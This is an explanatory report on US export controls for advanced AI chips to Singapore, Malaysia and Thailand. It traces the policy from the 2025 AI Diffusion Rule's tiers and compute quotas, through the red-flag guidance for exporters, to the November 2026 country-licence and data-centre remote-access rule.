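# US AI chip export policy toward Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, from the AI Diffusion Rule to country licensing

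## What the AI Diffusion Rule meant for Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand

The United States controls exports of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips, the data-centre processors used to train and run AI models, mainly to keep them out of China. Since January 2025 it has tried three ways of applying those controls to Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. The third, in force since 19 November 2026, requires sellers to get a US government licence to ship advanced AI chips to any of the three, or to Indonesia or Brazil, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters in the United States and the seller files certain reports. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, imposed that requirement in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). In the same document, BIS formally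 repealed the first approach, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have given each of these countries a quota of computing power.

### Export licences and the position before 2025

An export licence is US government permission for a particular export, re-export or transfer of a controlled item. A re-export is a shipment from one foreign country to another, so a distributor in Singapore sending chips on to Thailand has to check US rules. BIS decides applications under published policies. Under a "presumption of approval" it expects to grant the licence, under a "presumption of denial" it expects to refuse, and under a "policy of denial" it is almost certain to refuse.

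Most advanced AI chips never enter the United States. Nvidia, the largest seller, designs its chips in California and has them made in Taiwan. US law still covers them through what BIS calls foreign direct product rules. The regulatory text, which the policy database AGORA reproduces in *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), brings a foreign-made chip under US jurisdiction if the chip is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose major equipment is such a product. Leading chip plants depend on American tools and design software, so in practice the second ground alone covers nearly every chip worth controlling.

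US chip controls target China for military reasons. In October 2022 BIS began to require a licence for shipping advanced chips there. BIS later wrote in the Diffusion Rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), that it had found China could use the chips to modernise its armed forces, design better weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, and run mass surveillance. China also belongs to Country Group D:5, the list of countries under a US arms embargo, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. BIS adds Macau to D:5 in its chip provisions and counts Hong Kong as part of China.

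A control on shipments to China doesn't stop a Chinese company from opening a subsidiary in Singapore and taking delivery there. BIS tried to close this gap with a second set of rules, which took effect on 17 November 2023 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023). Under the rules' headquarters test, a seller needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a company anywhere in the world if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau.

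At the end of 2024, universities and data-centre companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand could generally buy as many Nvidia chips as they could afford without anyone having to apply for a US export licence. This did not apply to local subsidiaries of Chinese firms.

### Three groups of countries

BIS released the Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. The Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025) ranked it among that administration's most ambitious acts of economic and technological policy. The rule would make a licence the default requirement for sending an advanced AI chip to any destination, with exceptions based on where the chip was going and who would own it.

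Commentators speak of three tiers, though their counts vary a little. The top-tier list has 19 entries, but most summaries give 18 because one entry is the United States. Twelve of the foreign entries are in Europe: the United Kingdom, Norway and ten members of the European Union (France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Ireland, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Sweden and Finland). The other six are Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia, New Zealand and Canada. Companies from these places could keep buying without a licence once they certified that they would follow certain conditions. The bottom tier was D:5 plus Macau, where the existing near-ban stayed in place. The middle tier was everywhere else, so BIS gave no number for it. Zipp (2025), in *The Final Countdown*, a blog post for the trade-services firm TecEx, put it at around 150 countries.

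Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand fell into the middle tier by default. To make the top list, a destination needed a government that had taken measures to prevent the diversion of advanced technology to buyers or countries that US rules bar from having it. It also needed a business environment that would encourage firms to use advanced AI in the common security and foreign policy interests of the United States and its allies. BIS gave only these general criteria and made no findings about the particular countries it had left off.

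The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) described the 18 top-tier countries as allies that had explicitly sided with Washington on China. That fits most of the list, but it is hard to find a single criterion that explains all of it. *Silent Saboteurs* (Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen 2025), an analysis for the research firm Rhodium Group, points out that when BIS tightened its controls on chipmaking tools in December 2024, it left both South Korea and Singapore off its list of exempt partners. Six weeks later, South Korea was in the top tier and Singapore was not. The middle tier was hardly a judgment on Southeast Asia in particular, since it also included Switzerland and more than half of the European Union's members.

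BIS gave three reasons for regulating at this scale. First, any export of advanced models, or of the means to make them, raises the risk of theft or diversion, even when the buyer is trustworthy and the country is an ally. Second, the world cannot get the full economic and social benefit of AI unless vetted organisations abroad can obtain chips in large quantities. Third, the United States has to keep its technological lead, and its companies may need to build large clusters overseas to do so. Earlier controls were based on the premise that even a small number of chips is dangerous in the wrong hands, but BIS now considered a very large number a risk almost anywhere, because training the most advanced models takes a large cluster. It therefore wanted the biggest clusters in places with "comparatively low risks of diversion or misuse". It also cited public reporting that Chinese companies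 had used subsidiaries in countries not covered by the controls to buy restricted chips.

### What a buyer in the middle tier could do

BIS wrote all of its limits in total processing performance (TPP), a measure of a chip's computing power that can be summed over any number of chips. The formula is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed, in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. The formula doubles it because each multiply-accumulate counts as two ordinary operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is usually the speed printed on the data sheet. If a chip runs at several bit lengths, the highest result counts. BIS disregards the doubled speed that manufacturers often advertise, which relies on skipping zeros in the data ("sparsity").

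Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for comparisons in early 2025, has a peak speed of about 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits. Multiplying that by the bit length gives a TPP of roughly 15,800. The result is the same at 8 bits, because the speed doubles and the bit length halves. The new worldwide licence requirement applied to data-centre chips from 4,800 TPP, or from a lower TPP if their processing power was concentrated in a small area. The H100 has more than three times the 4,800 threshold. Each middle-tier country's quota was 790 million TPP, enough for 50,000 chips at 15,800 TPP each, or 25,000 newer chips with twice the TPP.

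| Route | Open to | Limit | In H100s, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-order exception | Any buyer without a D:5 or Macau parent | 26.9 million TPP per buyer per calendar year | 1,700 |
| Licence under the country quota | Any buyer without a D:5 or Macau parent | 790 million TPP per country, 2025 to 2027 | 50,000 |
| National validated end user | Approved data-centre owner, one country at a time | 633 million TPP in early 2025, rising to 5.064 billion in 2027, per company per country | 40,000 rising to 320,000 |
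| Universal validated end user | Approved data-centre owner with headquarters in the top tier | 7% of the company's own computing power in any one middle-tier country, 25% outside the top tier as a whole | Depends on the company |

Orders under the small-order exception needed no licence, but the buyer had to certify that it was still under its annual limit. The seller had to pass the certificate to BIS and give advance notice of any shipment of 3.2 million TPP, about 200 H100s. Sales had to go directly to the final owner, so a local distributor could not use the exception. BIS counted purchases at the level of the ultimate parent company, which stopped a buyer from multiplying its allowance by setting up subsidiaries.

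Above that level, the buyer needed a licence, with a purchase order attached. BIS would presume approval until the country had used up its quota, then switch to a policy of denial. The quota of 790 million TPP capped the total installed over the whole period from 2025 to 2027 and did not renew each year. Chips exported before 2025 did not count, and broken or resold chips were subtracted from the total. A government that gave Washington satisfactory assurances about protecting the chips could have its quota raised by up to 100%. The rule was unclear about a US company's data centre in Malaysia, which seemed to fall both under the quota, because of its location, and under a separate presumption of approval for firms with a top-tier parent.

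A company planning a very large data centre would have sought validated end-user status, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) term for advance approval of a data-centre owner. Chips going to such an owner did not use up the host country's quota, as BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) confirmed. Local companies would have needed the national version, which required a separate approval for each country. Goujon and colleagues name Singapore's Singtel as a candidate. By the second quarter of 2025, one approved company could have held more computing power than the quota allowed all the unapproved buyers in its country together. BIS intended this, saying that the country quotas should encourage companies to qualify. It set the company limits to stay about 12 months, or one generation, behind the cluster size it thought the most advanced models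 would need.

Qualifying would have been difficult. The owner had to meet the security standard that the US government sets for cloud services holding its most sensitive unclassified data, keep windows out of the server rooms, and have either round-the-clock guard patrols or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. It had to stop depending on advanced chips and networking equipment from Chinese manufacturers, report its chip inventory twice a year, and give BIS a list of its customers. It also had to be able to show that the chips had not left the country, for instance by timing signals to nearby servers. It needed permission to train the most advanced class of model in a middle-tier country. Under the guidelines, national status also depended on an arrangement between the two governments, which no company could secure by itself.

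The universal version was for companies from top-tier countries, mainly the big American cloud providers. One approval covered data centres almost anywhere, provided the company kept at least 75% of its computing power in top-tier countries and, if it was American, at least half in the United States. For many customers in Bangkok or Kuala Lumpur, renting capacity in an American company's data centre would have been the practical way to get access to AI chips.

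A Malaysian-owned company that wanted 10,000 H100s in the second half of 2025 would have needed a licence, because that many chips amount to about 158 million TPP, nearly six times the small-order limit. BIS would probably have granted the licence, and that one project would have used a fifth of Malaysia's quota to the end of 2027. Growing to 100,000 chips would have taken 1.58 billion TPP, which is twice the country quota and all of a doubled one. The company would have needed national validated status, and even then the company limit would have been too low until the last quarter of 2025, when it was due to rise to almost exactly 1.58 billion TPP. An American cloud provider putting 100,000 of the same chips in Malaysia would have needed the equivalent of 1.4 million H100s worldwide to stay within its 7% limit.

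### The objections of early 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave sellers until 15 May 2025 to comply with the rule and took comments in the meantime. BIS (2025) had logged 67 comments by mid-May.

The chip industry disliked the rule. Zipp quotes an unnamed large AI chip maker as calling the controls "misguided". Goujon and colleagues argue that the rule was highly interventionist, that its ratios and caps defied market logic in places, and that its fixed numbers were likely to go out of date as the technology moved. The administration replied that most customers would not notice the rule. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), orders of up to roughly 1,700 chips needed no licence, and the great majority of orders were smaller than that. BIS added that companies could plan around the published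 three-year schedule, and that it would review the allocations for later years annually.

The point about small orders is a good answer for a university or a hospital but a weak one for a data-centre developer, because the number of orders is a poor measure of where the computing power goes. One order for 50,000 chips is as large as about thirty orders at the exemption limit.

Malaysia and Singapore had more at stake than most middle-tier countries. Defenders of the rule often argued that it affected only a few places, because most of the world's AI data-centre capacity was already in the United States and the top tier. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, replied that this "grossly understates" the damage to economies such as Malaysia, which had been on course to become the third-largest data-centre country in the world by 2026. The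 supporters' best response was that the validated end-user routes, which were outside the quota, could have allowed a good deal of building. How much is hard to say, because it depended for American providers on how fast they grew at home, and for Malaysian providers on whether Kuala Lumpur and Washington could reach an arrangement.

Others objected to ranking countries at all. The Diplomat criticized the plan as creating a two-tier world order in which a small group would dominate the rest, and called it very unlikely to work. Goujon and colleagues noted that middle-tier countries had no defined way to move up. BIS offered cooperative governments the doubled quota and had published the two conditions for the top list, but it set out no procedure for a country such as Singapore to show that it met them.

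The most far-reaching objection was that quotas would push middle-tier countries towards China. CSIS argued that countries short of American chips would rely on open-source AI, where DeepSeek and other Chinese developers were becoming the main contributors, and that the rule might create the rival technology base it was meant to prevent. DeepSeek had released its R1 reasoning model on 20 January 2025, one week after the rule came out, at a small fraction of the price of OpenAI's comparable model. Supporters could answer that the rule rationed large clusters but did not restrict the use of AI. BIS placed no new restrictions on using American models over the internet or on openly published models. The White House presented the rule as a way to make sure that "the world’s AI runs on American rails".

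Much of this disagreement is about timing. Goujon and colleagues read the rule as an attempt to tie other countries to American infrastructure before China could make enough chips to offer an alternative, and they doubted that the US could count on having that much time. They cited a *Financial Times* report that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC had doubled the share of usable chips on its line for Huawei's AI processors, from 20% to 40%, in about a year. But they did not think that DeepSeek's efficiency had undermined the premise of the quotas, that large clusters are necessary. They expected developers elsewhere to adopt the same techniques and build bigger models with them.

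These forecasts were never tested, because BIS never enforced the rule. In May 2025, as the compliance date approached, its enforcement officials were told not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The rule stayed in the regulations until November 2026, but no buyer in Singapore, Malaysia or Thailand ever had to keep purchases within its quotas.

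## The May 2025 rescission and the checks asked of exporters

On 13 May 2025, two days before sellers had to start complying, BIS announced that it was rescinding the Diffusion Rule and would issue a replacement "in the future". Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department under secretary in charge of BIS, had told enforcement officials to ignore the rule in the meantime. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), BIS said the rule would have "stifled American innovation", imposed new regulatory burdens on companies, and harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". According to the law firm Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, BIS had also called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a much simpler one.

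The same day, BIS published three guidance documents that together set out a different way of protecting chips sold into Southeast Asia. Sellers would not need permission to ship to Singapore, Malaysia or Thailand, but they would be held responsible for who their customers were and what those customers did with the chips.

### A rule in force but not enforced

A US agency can repeal a regulation only by publishing another regulation, not by issuing a press release, so the Diffusion Rule remained law until November 2026.

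Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, to look at the announcement. Under the Congressional Review Act, an agency must send a new rule to Congress before it takes effect, and Congress can then vote to strike it down. Commerce argued that it had only begun the repeal and that it had discretion not to enforce the rule. On 12 May 2026, in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), GAO accepted that the repeal was not yet final, since Commerce had taken none of the steps needed to complete it. But it found that the order not to enforce was final, and was itself a rule that Commerce had to submit to Congress. An agency may choose which violations to pursue first, but in GAO's view Commerce had gone further and lifted everyone's obligations. Commerce had itself predicted a "significant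 positive impact on the marketplace and third parties".

BIS did not start enforcing the rule after this decision, but sellers still faced some legal risk. The law firm Pillsbury advised them to keep checking their transactions against the Diffusion Rule because the government has five years to bring a case, though the firm thought companies could argue that they had relied on the announcement. For buyers, the situation returned to what it had been in December 2024, as the law firm Miller & Chevalier had expected in its *Trade Compliance Flash*.

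### The case for relying on sellers

In BIS's brief defence of the new approach, Kessler promised a "bold, inclusive strategy" of sharing American technology with trusted countries while keeping it from adversaries.

One argument for relying on exporters' checks is that country quotas don't separate honest buyers from fronts. Under the Diffusion Rule, an honest Malaysian data-centre company and a front for a Chinese one would have drawn on the same allowance, and a front willing to sign a false certificate could have bought about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. The two companies differ in who owns them, who their customers are, and whether there is a working data centre at the delivery address. The seller can find these things out more easily than an official in Washington, because it negotiates with the buyer and can visit the site. An official deciding a licence application would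 depend heavily on papers the seller had collected anyway. A seller that is liable for what it chose not to notice has a reason to look. Honest buyers also get their chips without a wait, and Washington doesn't have to rank friendly governments.

### Red flags and "knowledge"

In export law, a red flag is a fact about a transaction that requires the seller to inquire further before shipping. BIS listed eleven new red flags for AI chips in its *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025).

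Several red flags concern the customer. It may have bought no advanced chips before October 2022, when the controls on China began, or its purchases may have jumped since then. It may have almost no online presence, or an English website that differs suspiciously from the version in another language. It may also refuse to say where its parent company has its headquarters. Other flags concern the order, such as an unknown delivery address, a freight forwarder named as the final recipient, or an end user whose address is a law office. Two more concern the data centre. One applies if the site can't confirm that it has the power, cooling and space to run the servers. The other applies if a company that rents out computing power can't confirm that none of its users has its headquarters in China.

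BIS also recommended that sellers check when a new customer was formed and who owns it, and get a signed certificate saying who will use the chips and for what. Sellers should also ask the data centre to confirm in writing that the buyer may operate there and that the site can run the equipment. BIS called site visits or independent audits best practice and advised extra scrutiny of any data centre able to run 10 megawatts or more of AI servers. It recommended these steps especially for countries outside Country Group A:1, including Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. The group is drawn mainly from the members of an export-control pact.

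The guidance created no new licence requirement, but it mattered because several US export controls apply only if the seller knows something about the buyer or the intended use, and the regulations count awareness that a fact is highly probable as knowledge. Officials can infer that awareness from evidence that the seller disregarded the facts or deliberately avoided learning them, which BIS calls "self-blinding".

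A seller that sees a red flag therefore has to ask about it. The sale can go ahead if the answer resolves the concern; otherwise, the seller should drop the sale or submit the facts to BIS in a licence application. If the seller ships anyway and the chips were meant for a prohibited user, BIS can cite the ignored flag as evidence that the seller knew. In *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement*, the law firm Hughes Hubbard interpreted the May 2025 documents as preparation for more such cases.

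### An order from Johor

Suppose a company formed in the Malaysian state of Johor in February 2025 asks a distributor in Singapore for 1,000 servers with eight H100s each. Under the Diffusion Rule, those 8,000 chips would have needed a licence and used about 16% of Malaysia's quota. After 13 May 2025, shipping the servers to Malaysia did not in itself require a licence.

The exporter still had many things to ask the buyer about. The buyer is too new to have bought chips before October 2022. Its registered address is an accountant's office, and a holding company in the British Virgin Islands owns most of its shares. It plans to put the servers in a leased hall and rent them out by the hour. An eight-chip H100 server can draw about 10 kilowatts, so the whole order could draw roughly 10 megawatts, the level at which BIS wanted extra scrutiny.

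The distributor visits the hall, gets the landlord's written confirmation, and asks who owns the holding company. If the ultimate parent is in Shenzhen, the sale needs a licence under the headquarters test of 2023. If the buyer refuses to say, the red flag remains unresolved and the distributor shouldn't ship. If the owners are a Malaysian family, and the company certifies that it won't train AI models for Chinese customers, the distributor can deliver all 8,000 chips without applying to BIS or notifying it.

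### Training models for Chinese customers

Rentals were a further problem because a Chinese company that couldn't have Nvidia chips delivered to Shanghai could generally rent the same chips in Johor. BIS had said in 2009, and again in 2014, that its export rules don't cover providing computing capacity through the cloud, as the law firm Wiley explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

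BIS (2025) made this riskier with a policy statement on chips used to train AI models, also dated 13 May. It described three situations that might require a licence:

- A company supplies chips to a cloud provider, knowing that the provider will use them to train models for a company with headquarters in China, another D:5 country or Macau.
- A cloud provider that already has the chips turns them over to such training. US rules count a change of user or use within one country as a transfer.
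- A US person supports the training, for instance under a service contract or as an employee.

In each case the licence requirement depends on knowledge that the model will serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. This condition is narrow, and a Malaysian provider training a shopping assistant for a Chinese retailer would not normally meet it. The statement also does not cover inference, the running of a finished model, although BIS's announcement had mentioned both inference and training.

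Cloud providers in Southeast Asia still had reason to worry. BIS warned that it could put a foreign company on the Entity List for training models that could support such uses, even if the company had broken no rule. Companies on the list generally can't receive American technology without a licence, so a provider that depends on Nvidia hardware could lose its supply. In its red-flag guidance, BIS also went further than the law, suggesting that sellers ask cloud customers to attest that they were not training models for D:5 companies for any purpose. A seller that followed this advice would be pressing its customers to give up mostly legal business, while a competitor that did only what the rules required would not.

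In the remaining document, BIS warned companies that using certain Huawei Ascend chips could violate US export rules because Huawei had probably developed the chips in breach of those rules, according to Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*.

### How much depended on the seller

The approach is weak because BIS left so much to the sellers. It offered most of the checks as recommendations, and told companies that already used customer certificates to consider whether its suggestions were worth adding. Sellers kept the completed certificates in their own files, so BIS would usually see them only in an investigation, after the chips had been delivered, and would then have to prove what the seller knew.

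A seller that asks hard questions also risks losing the order to one that doesn't. The ban on self-blinding is meant to counter this, but it works only if sellers think BIS is likely to catch violations. Even a conscientious seller may fail to trace the owner. A Chinese columnist quoted by Asia Times pointed out that corporate structures can run through several jurisdictions, and that foreign governments have no duty to help Washington trace them.

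Some of the flags are also too broad to be much use by themselves. One is that the customer bought no advanced chips before October 2022, which is true of many honest data-centre companies because the AI boom began at about the same time as the chip controls. This flag fits Megaspeed, a Singapore company spun off from a Chinese gaming firm in 2023, which Commerce was investigating by October 2025 over Nvidia chips bought through its Malaysian subsidiary, but it would also fit a legitimate newcomer in Johor.

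### The confusion over Chinese-owned buyers

For a year, many sellers were unsure even whether they needed a licence to export chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in a country such as Malaysia. *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, traces the confusion to a change in how the regulations were drafted. The 2023 headquarters test was originally a separate provision. In January 2025, BIS moved the test for the more powerful class of chips into the Diffusion Rule's new worldwide licence requirement, but left it where it was for a less powerful class. BIS then announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, without listing which provisions it meant. On one reading, a Chinese-owned company in Kuala Lumpur still needed a licence for the weaker chips but could buy Nvidia's best ones without one.

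In late May 2026 an unsigned paper circulated in Washington claiming that "the floodgates have quietly opened". BIS responded on 31 May with *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), which said that the 2023 requirement had never lapsed. The promise not to enforce covered only buyers without a parent in a D:5 country or Macau, and everyone else should "continue to seek" licences.

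The May 2025 documents give BIS's reading some support. The red-flag guidance urged sellers to check whether a customer had a Chinese parent, which suggests that the answer mattered. But BIS did not say in the guidance that such a customer needed a licence, and the notice it suggested sellers give to customers mentioned only shipments to restricted destinations. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, blamed BIS for the confusion because it had stopped enforcing some rules without making clear which ones.

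It is uncertain how many chips Chinese subsidiaries bought that year. One unnamed chip-industry source put the number in the hundreds of thousands, according to The Star's *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms* (2026), a Reuters report. McGuire's view that the buying was "very likely at scale" does not include a number. If the estimate is right, the quantities were very large, since 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips have at least four times the computing power that Malaysia's quota under the Diffusion Rule would have allowed through 2027. Nvidia said the clarification changed nothing for it because Commerce had already imposed the licence requirement on the company in a letter. If so, large sales of Nvidia chips would have had to go through other firms, perhaps the server makers and distributors that resell them.

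The redrafting also removed a condition from the headquarters test for the most powerful chips. The 2023 test applied only if the seller had "knowledge" of the Chinese parent. Hogan Lovells concluded that BIS could now penalise a seller for shipping these chips to a Chinese-owned company even if the seller didn't know who owned it. The Singapore distributor's checks would make that mistake less likely but would not be a complete defence.

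BIS let genuine data-centre operators go on using and servicing the chips they had "until further notice", and did not try to undo past sales. McGuire complained that it had left a second gap by not saying it would enforce the extra checks the rules require of chip manufacturers such as Taiwan's TSMC. Those checks are meant to stop Chinese front companies from ordering AI chips directly from the factory. A company in Singapore, Malaysia or Thailand with no Chinese parent could still buy as many chips as before without a licence.

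## Licences for named countries, from the July 2025 draft to the November 2026 rule

Seven weeks after BIS left sellers to check their customers, Bloomberg Law's *US Plans AI Chip Curbs on Malaysia, Thailand Over China Concerns* (2025) reported on 4 July that the Commerce Department was considering bringing licences back and had drafted a rule to restrict shipments of AI chips to Malaysia and Thailand. The story's sources, who asked not to be named because the discussions were private, warned that the draft could still change. BIS never published the draft.

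### The July 2025 draft

Officials wanted to stop China from getting Nvidia's advanced processors through intermediaries in the two countries. According to a fuller version of Bloomberg's report, which Malay Mail carried the next day, trade data showed that chip shipments to Malaysia had surged in recent months, although Malaysian officials had promised to scrutinise imports. In Singapore, prosecutors had charged three men with fraud over the final destination of AI servers that may have contained Nvidia chips, and sales to Malaysia were a focus of the case.

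Commerce planned to publish the new controls together with a formal repeal of the Diffusion Rule. A licence requirement for two countries would have replaced a worldwide one. The controls on China would have stayed in place, along with a 2023 anti-smuggling measure that covered more than 40 other countries.

The draft would have let companies headquartered in the United States and friendly countries keep shipping chips to Malaysia and Thailand without a licence for a few months after publication. Other exemptions would have protected the supply chain, because many chip companies use plants in Southeast Asia for steps such as packaging, which prepares a finished chip for use in a device.

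The draft, as reported, was far from a full replacement for the Diffusion Rule. It did not address the security of American chips in foreign data centres, which the Diffusion Rule had covered in detail, including guard patrols. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had told lawmakers that allies could buy AI chips "provided they’re run by an approved American data centre operator", but the draft did not settle how that would work. The reported provisions also did not limit the renting of chips to Chinese customers.

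### From the draft to a binding rule

Meanwhile, on 12 January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate foreigners' use of controlled items over the internet, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). Supporters thought the bill necessary because existing controls did "not clearly reach" rented computing power, in the words of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*. An earlier version had passed the House in 2024 but stalled in the Senate. The new bill had support in both parties, but industry groups and foreign governments were wary of giving BIS such broad power over a cross-border service, the Carnegie Endowment wrote in May 2026.

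BIS was also working on its promised replacement for the Diffusion Rule. On 26 February 2026 the White House office that reviews federal regulations received a final rule from BIS entitled "AI Action Plan Implementation". Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026) noted that this was the existing rulemaking under a new title. BIS had said it intended to rescind portions of the Diffusion Rule and issue "a more streamlined framework" for deploying American AI technology securely abroad. It did not repeal the Diffusion Rule that spring.

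BIS eventually repealed the Diffusion Rule as part of a new rule, released on 16 November 2026, that mostly added restrictions. In its press release, Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS acknowledged that it had not written the rule itself. The Treasury and the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy, had written it and directed the work.

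BIS normally drafts chip rules and then asks the State Department, the Treasury and the National Security Council for comments, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware abroad*. Chris McGuire, who had earlier criticised BIS over sales to Chinese subsidiaries, told *The Wall Street Journal* that the wording of the press release showed Commerce had resisted the rule "to the bitter end" until the White House forced it to publish. One sentence in a press release is weak evidence for that claim, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, a party to the dispute, had said something similar the week before. He said that the Treasury and other agencies had pushed for months for action on chip exports and on Megaspeed, and that Commerce had stood in the way.

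Megaspeed, the Singapore company that Commerce had been investigating since at least October 2025, had by then become a scandal. It was suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. According to TechSpot, it was also one of the firms that used billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to build data centres across Southeast Asia and sold the capacity to large Chinese technology companies. Tang (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *AI chip export restrictions target China's access to U.S. technology*, that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned the week before the rule came out, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed.

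Sending the chips to China without a licence would have broken US law, but renting them to Chinese customers from Malaysia was generally allowed. The November rule has a separate control for each activity. A country licence is meant to stop chips from leaving the place where the seller delivered them, and a data-centre control is meant to stop Chinese companies from using them remotely.

BIS issued the 132-page document as an interim final rule, so it took effect on 19 November 2026 even though BIS is accepting public comments until 19 January 2027. BIS relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to skip the usual advance notice, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). Shipments already in transit had a conditional 30-day grace period. The rule uses "super intelligence", or SI, in place of "artificial intelligence" because a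 presidential order changed the government's terminology.

### The country licence

Sellers now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil. They also need one to transfer such chips between companies within any of these countries, so a Malaysian data-centre owner needs a licence to sell its used H100s to another company in Malaysia.

The Bureau of Industry and Security gives diversion as its reason. In its summary, it describes the five as countries with "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", and a few pages later it calls the risk "unacceptable". The July 2025 draft had named only Malaysia and Thailand.

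The Secretary of Commerce may add more countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. Marco Rubio held both jobs in November 2026. BIS also says it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion of the rule. It threatens them with import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips and a lower standing in the US export control system, and it may put the companies involved on the Entity List.

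The licence requirement does not apply if the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. In return, whoever exports, re-exports or transfers the chips must file reports with the government, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). Stan (2026) writes in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that the reports are due every month.

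The July 2025 draft would have given relief to companies from friendly countries as well as American ones, but only for a few months. The rule's exemption covers only American companies and has no such time limit. A Japanese cloud company building in Johor therefore needs a licence for its chips, although Japan was in the top tier of the Diffusion Rule and the company could have applied for universal validated status under it.

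How much the requirement hurts everyone else depends on how BIS treats applications. In its overview of the rule, BIS says it will review applications under the data-centre control case by case, with no presumption for or against approval. It does not say this there about the country licence. A buyer in Bangkok cannot tell from the licence requirement alone how often BIS will approve applications or how long it will take.

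### The worldwide data-centre control

The second control applies everywhere, including in countries that don't need a country licence. A seller must get a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that gives a "significant" amount of computing power to a company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in China, another D:5 country or Macau. BIS counts anything above 12,000,000 TPP as significant. At about 15,800 TPP each, that is roughly 760 H100s:

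12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

Those chips would fill 95 eight-chip servers and draw about one megawatt, which is small by Johor's standards. The 8,000-chip order in the earlier example is more than ten times the threshold, so its owner could rent less than a tenth of the hall to a Chinese customer without a licence.

BIS adds up the computing power in "linked data centres", which are sites networked to operate as one by sharing resources, balancing workloads and replicating data, so an operator can't avoid the control by splitting a customer's computing power between them. Suppose a company rents 500 H100s to a Chinese developer at one site and 500 at another. Each site alone is below the threshold, but if the two are linked, the total is 15.8 million TPP and the company needs a licence. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing power that serves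 such customers from the rest.

The control also applies after delivery. If a data centre buys chips for local customers and later rents too many of them to a Chinese company, the owner, the operator or anyone else making the transfer needs a licence, even if it had no part in the original sale. Chips built into foreign-made servers are covered too, because BIS has ruled out the exemption that US rules often give foreign products with only a small share of American content.

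This design regulates the sale or transfer of the chip and makes the licence depend on who will use it. BIS could therefore act on rentals without waiting for the Remote Access Security Act, even though it had said in 2009 and 2014 that its rules don't cover rented computing power. BIS has not fully reversed that position, as Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* points out, but the exception is now much smaller.

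BIS also went well beyond its May 2025 policy, which covered only training for weapons or military-intelligence uses. A Chinese company's purpose now generally doesn't matter once it rents more than the threshold, and BIS's stated concern includes running advanced models as well as training them. In 2025 BIS mostly recommended that sellers look into their customers' ownership, but the new rule requires "robust due diligence" from chip exporters, data centres and foreign chip plants, including on indirect ownership or control by anyone in a D:5 country or Macau.

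The main exception is for commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show each user. BIS exempts them because it does not think they pose the same threat to national security. For example, a Chinese video-app company can rent 5,000 H100s in Johor to pick videos for its users without triggering the data-centre control. If it used the same chips to train a general-purpose chatbot, the data-centre operator would need a licence. The operator therefore has to know what its customer is running, which may be hard to tell from outside.

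Data centres that already provided significant computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. Otherwise, BIS writes, they may "face future export restrictions". Even without a fine, that is a serious threat to a company that depends on Nvidia for its next generation of chips. These operators could cite BIS's own statements of 2009 and 2014 to defend their past conduct. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's new assertions about the legal status of such earlier deployments "significant but contestable".

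### What BIS repealed and what it kept

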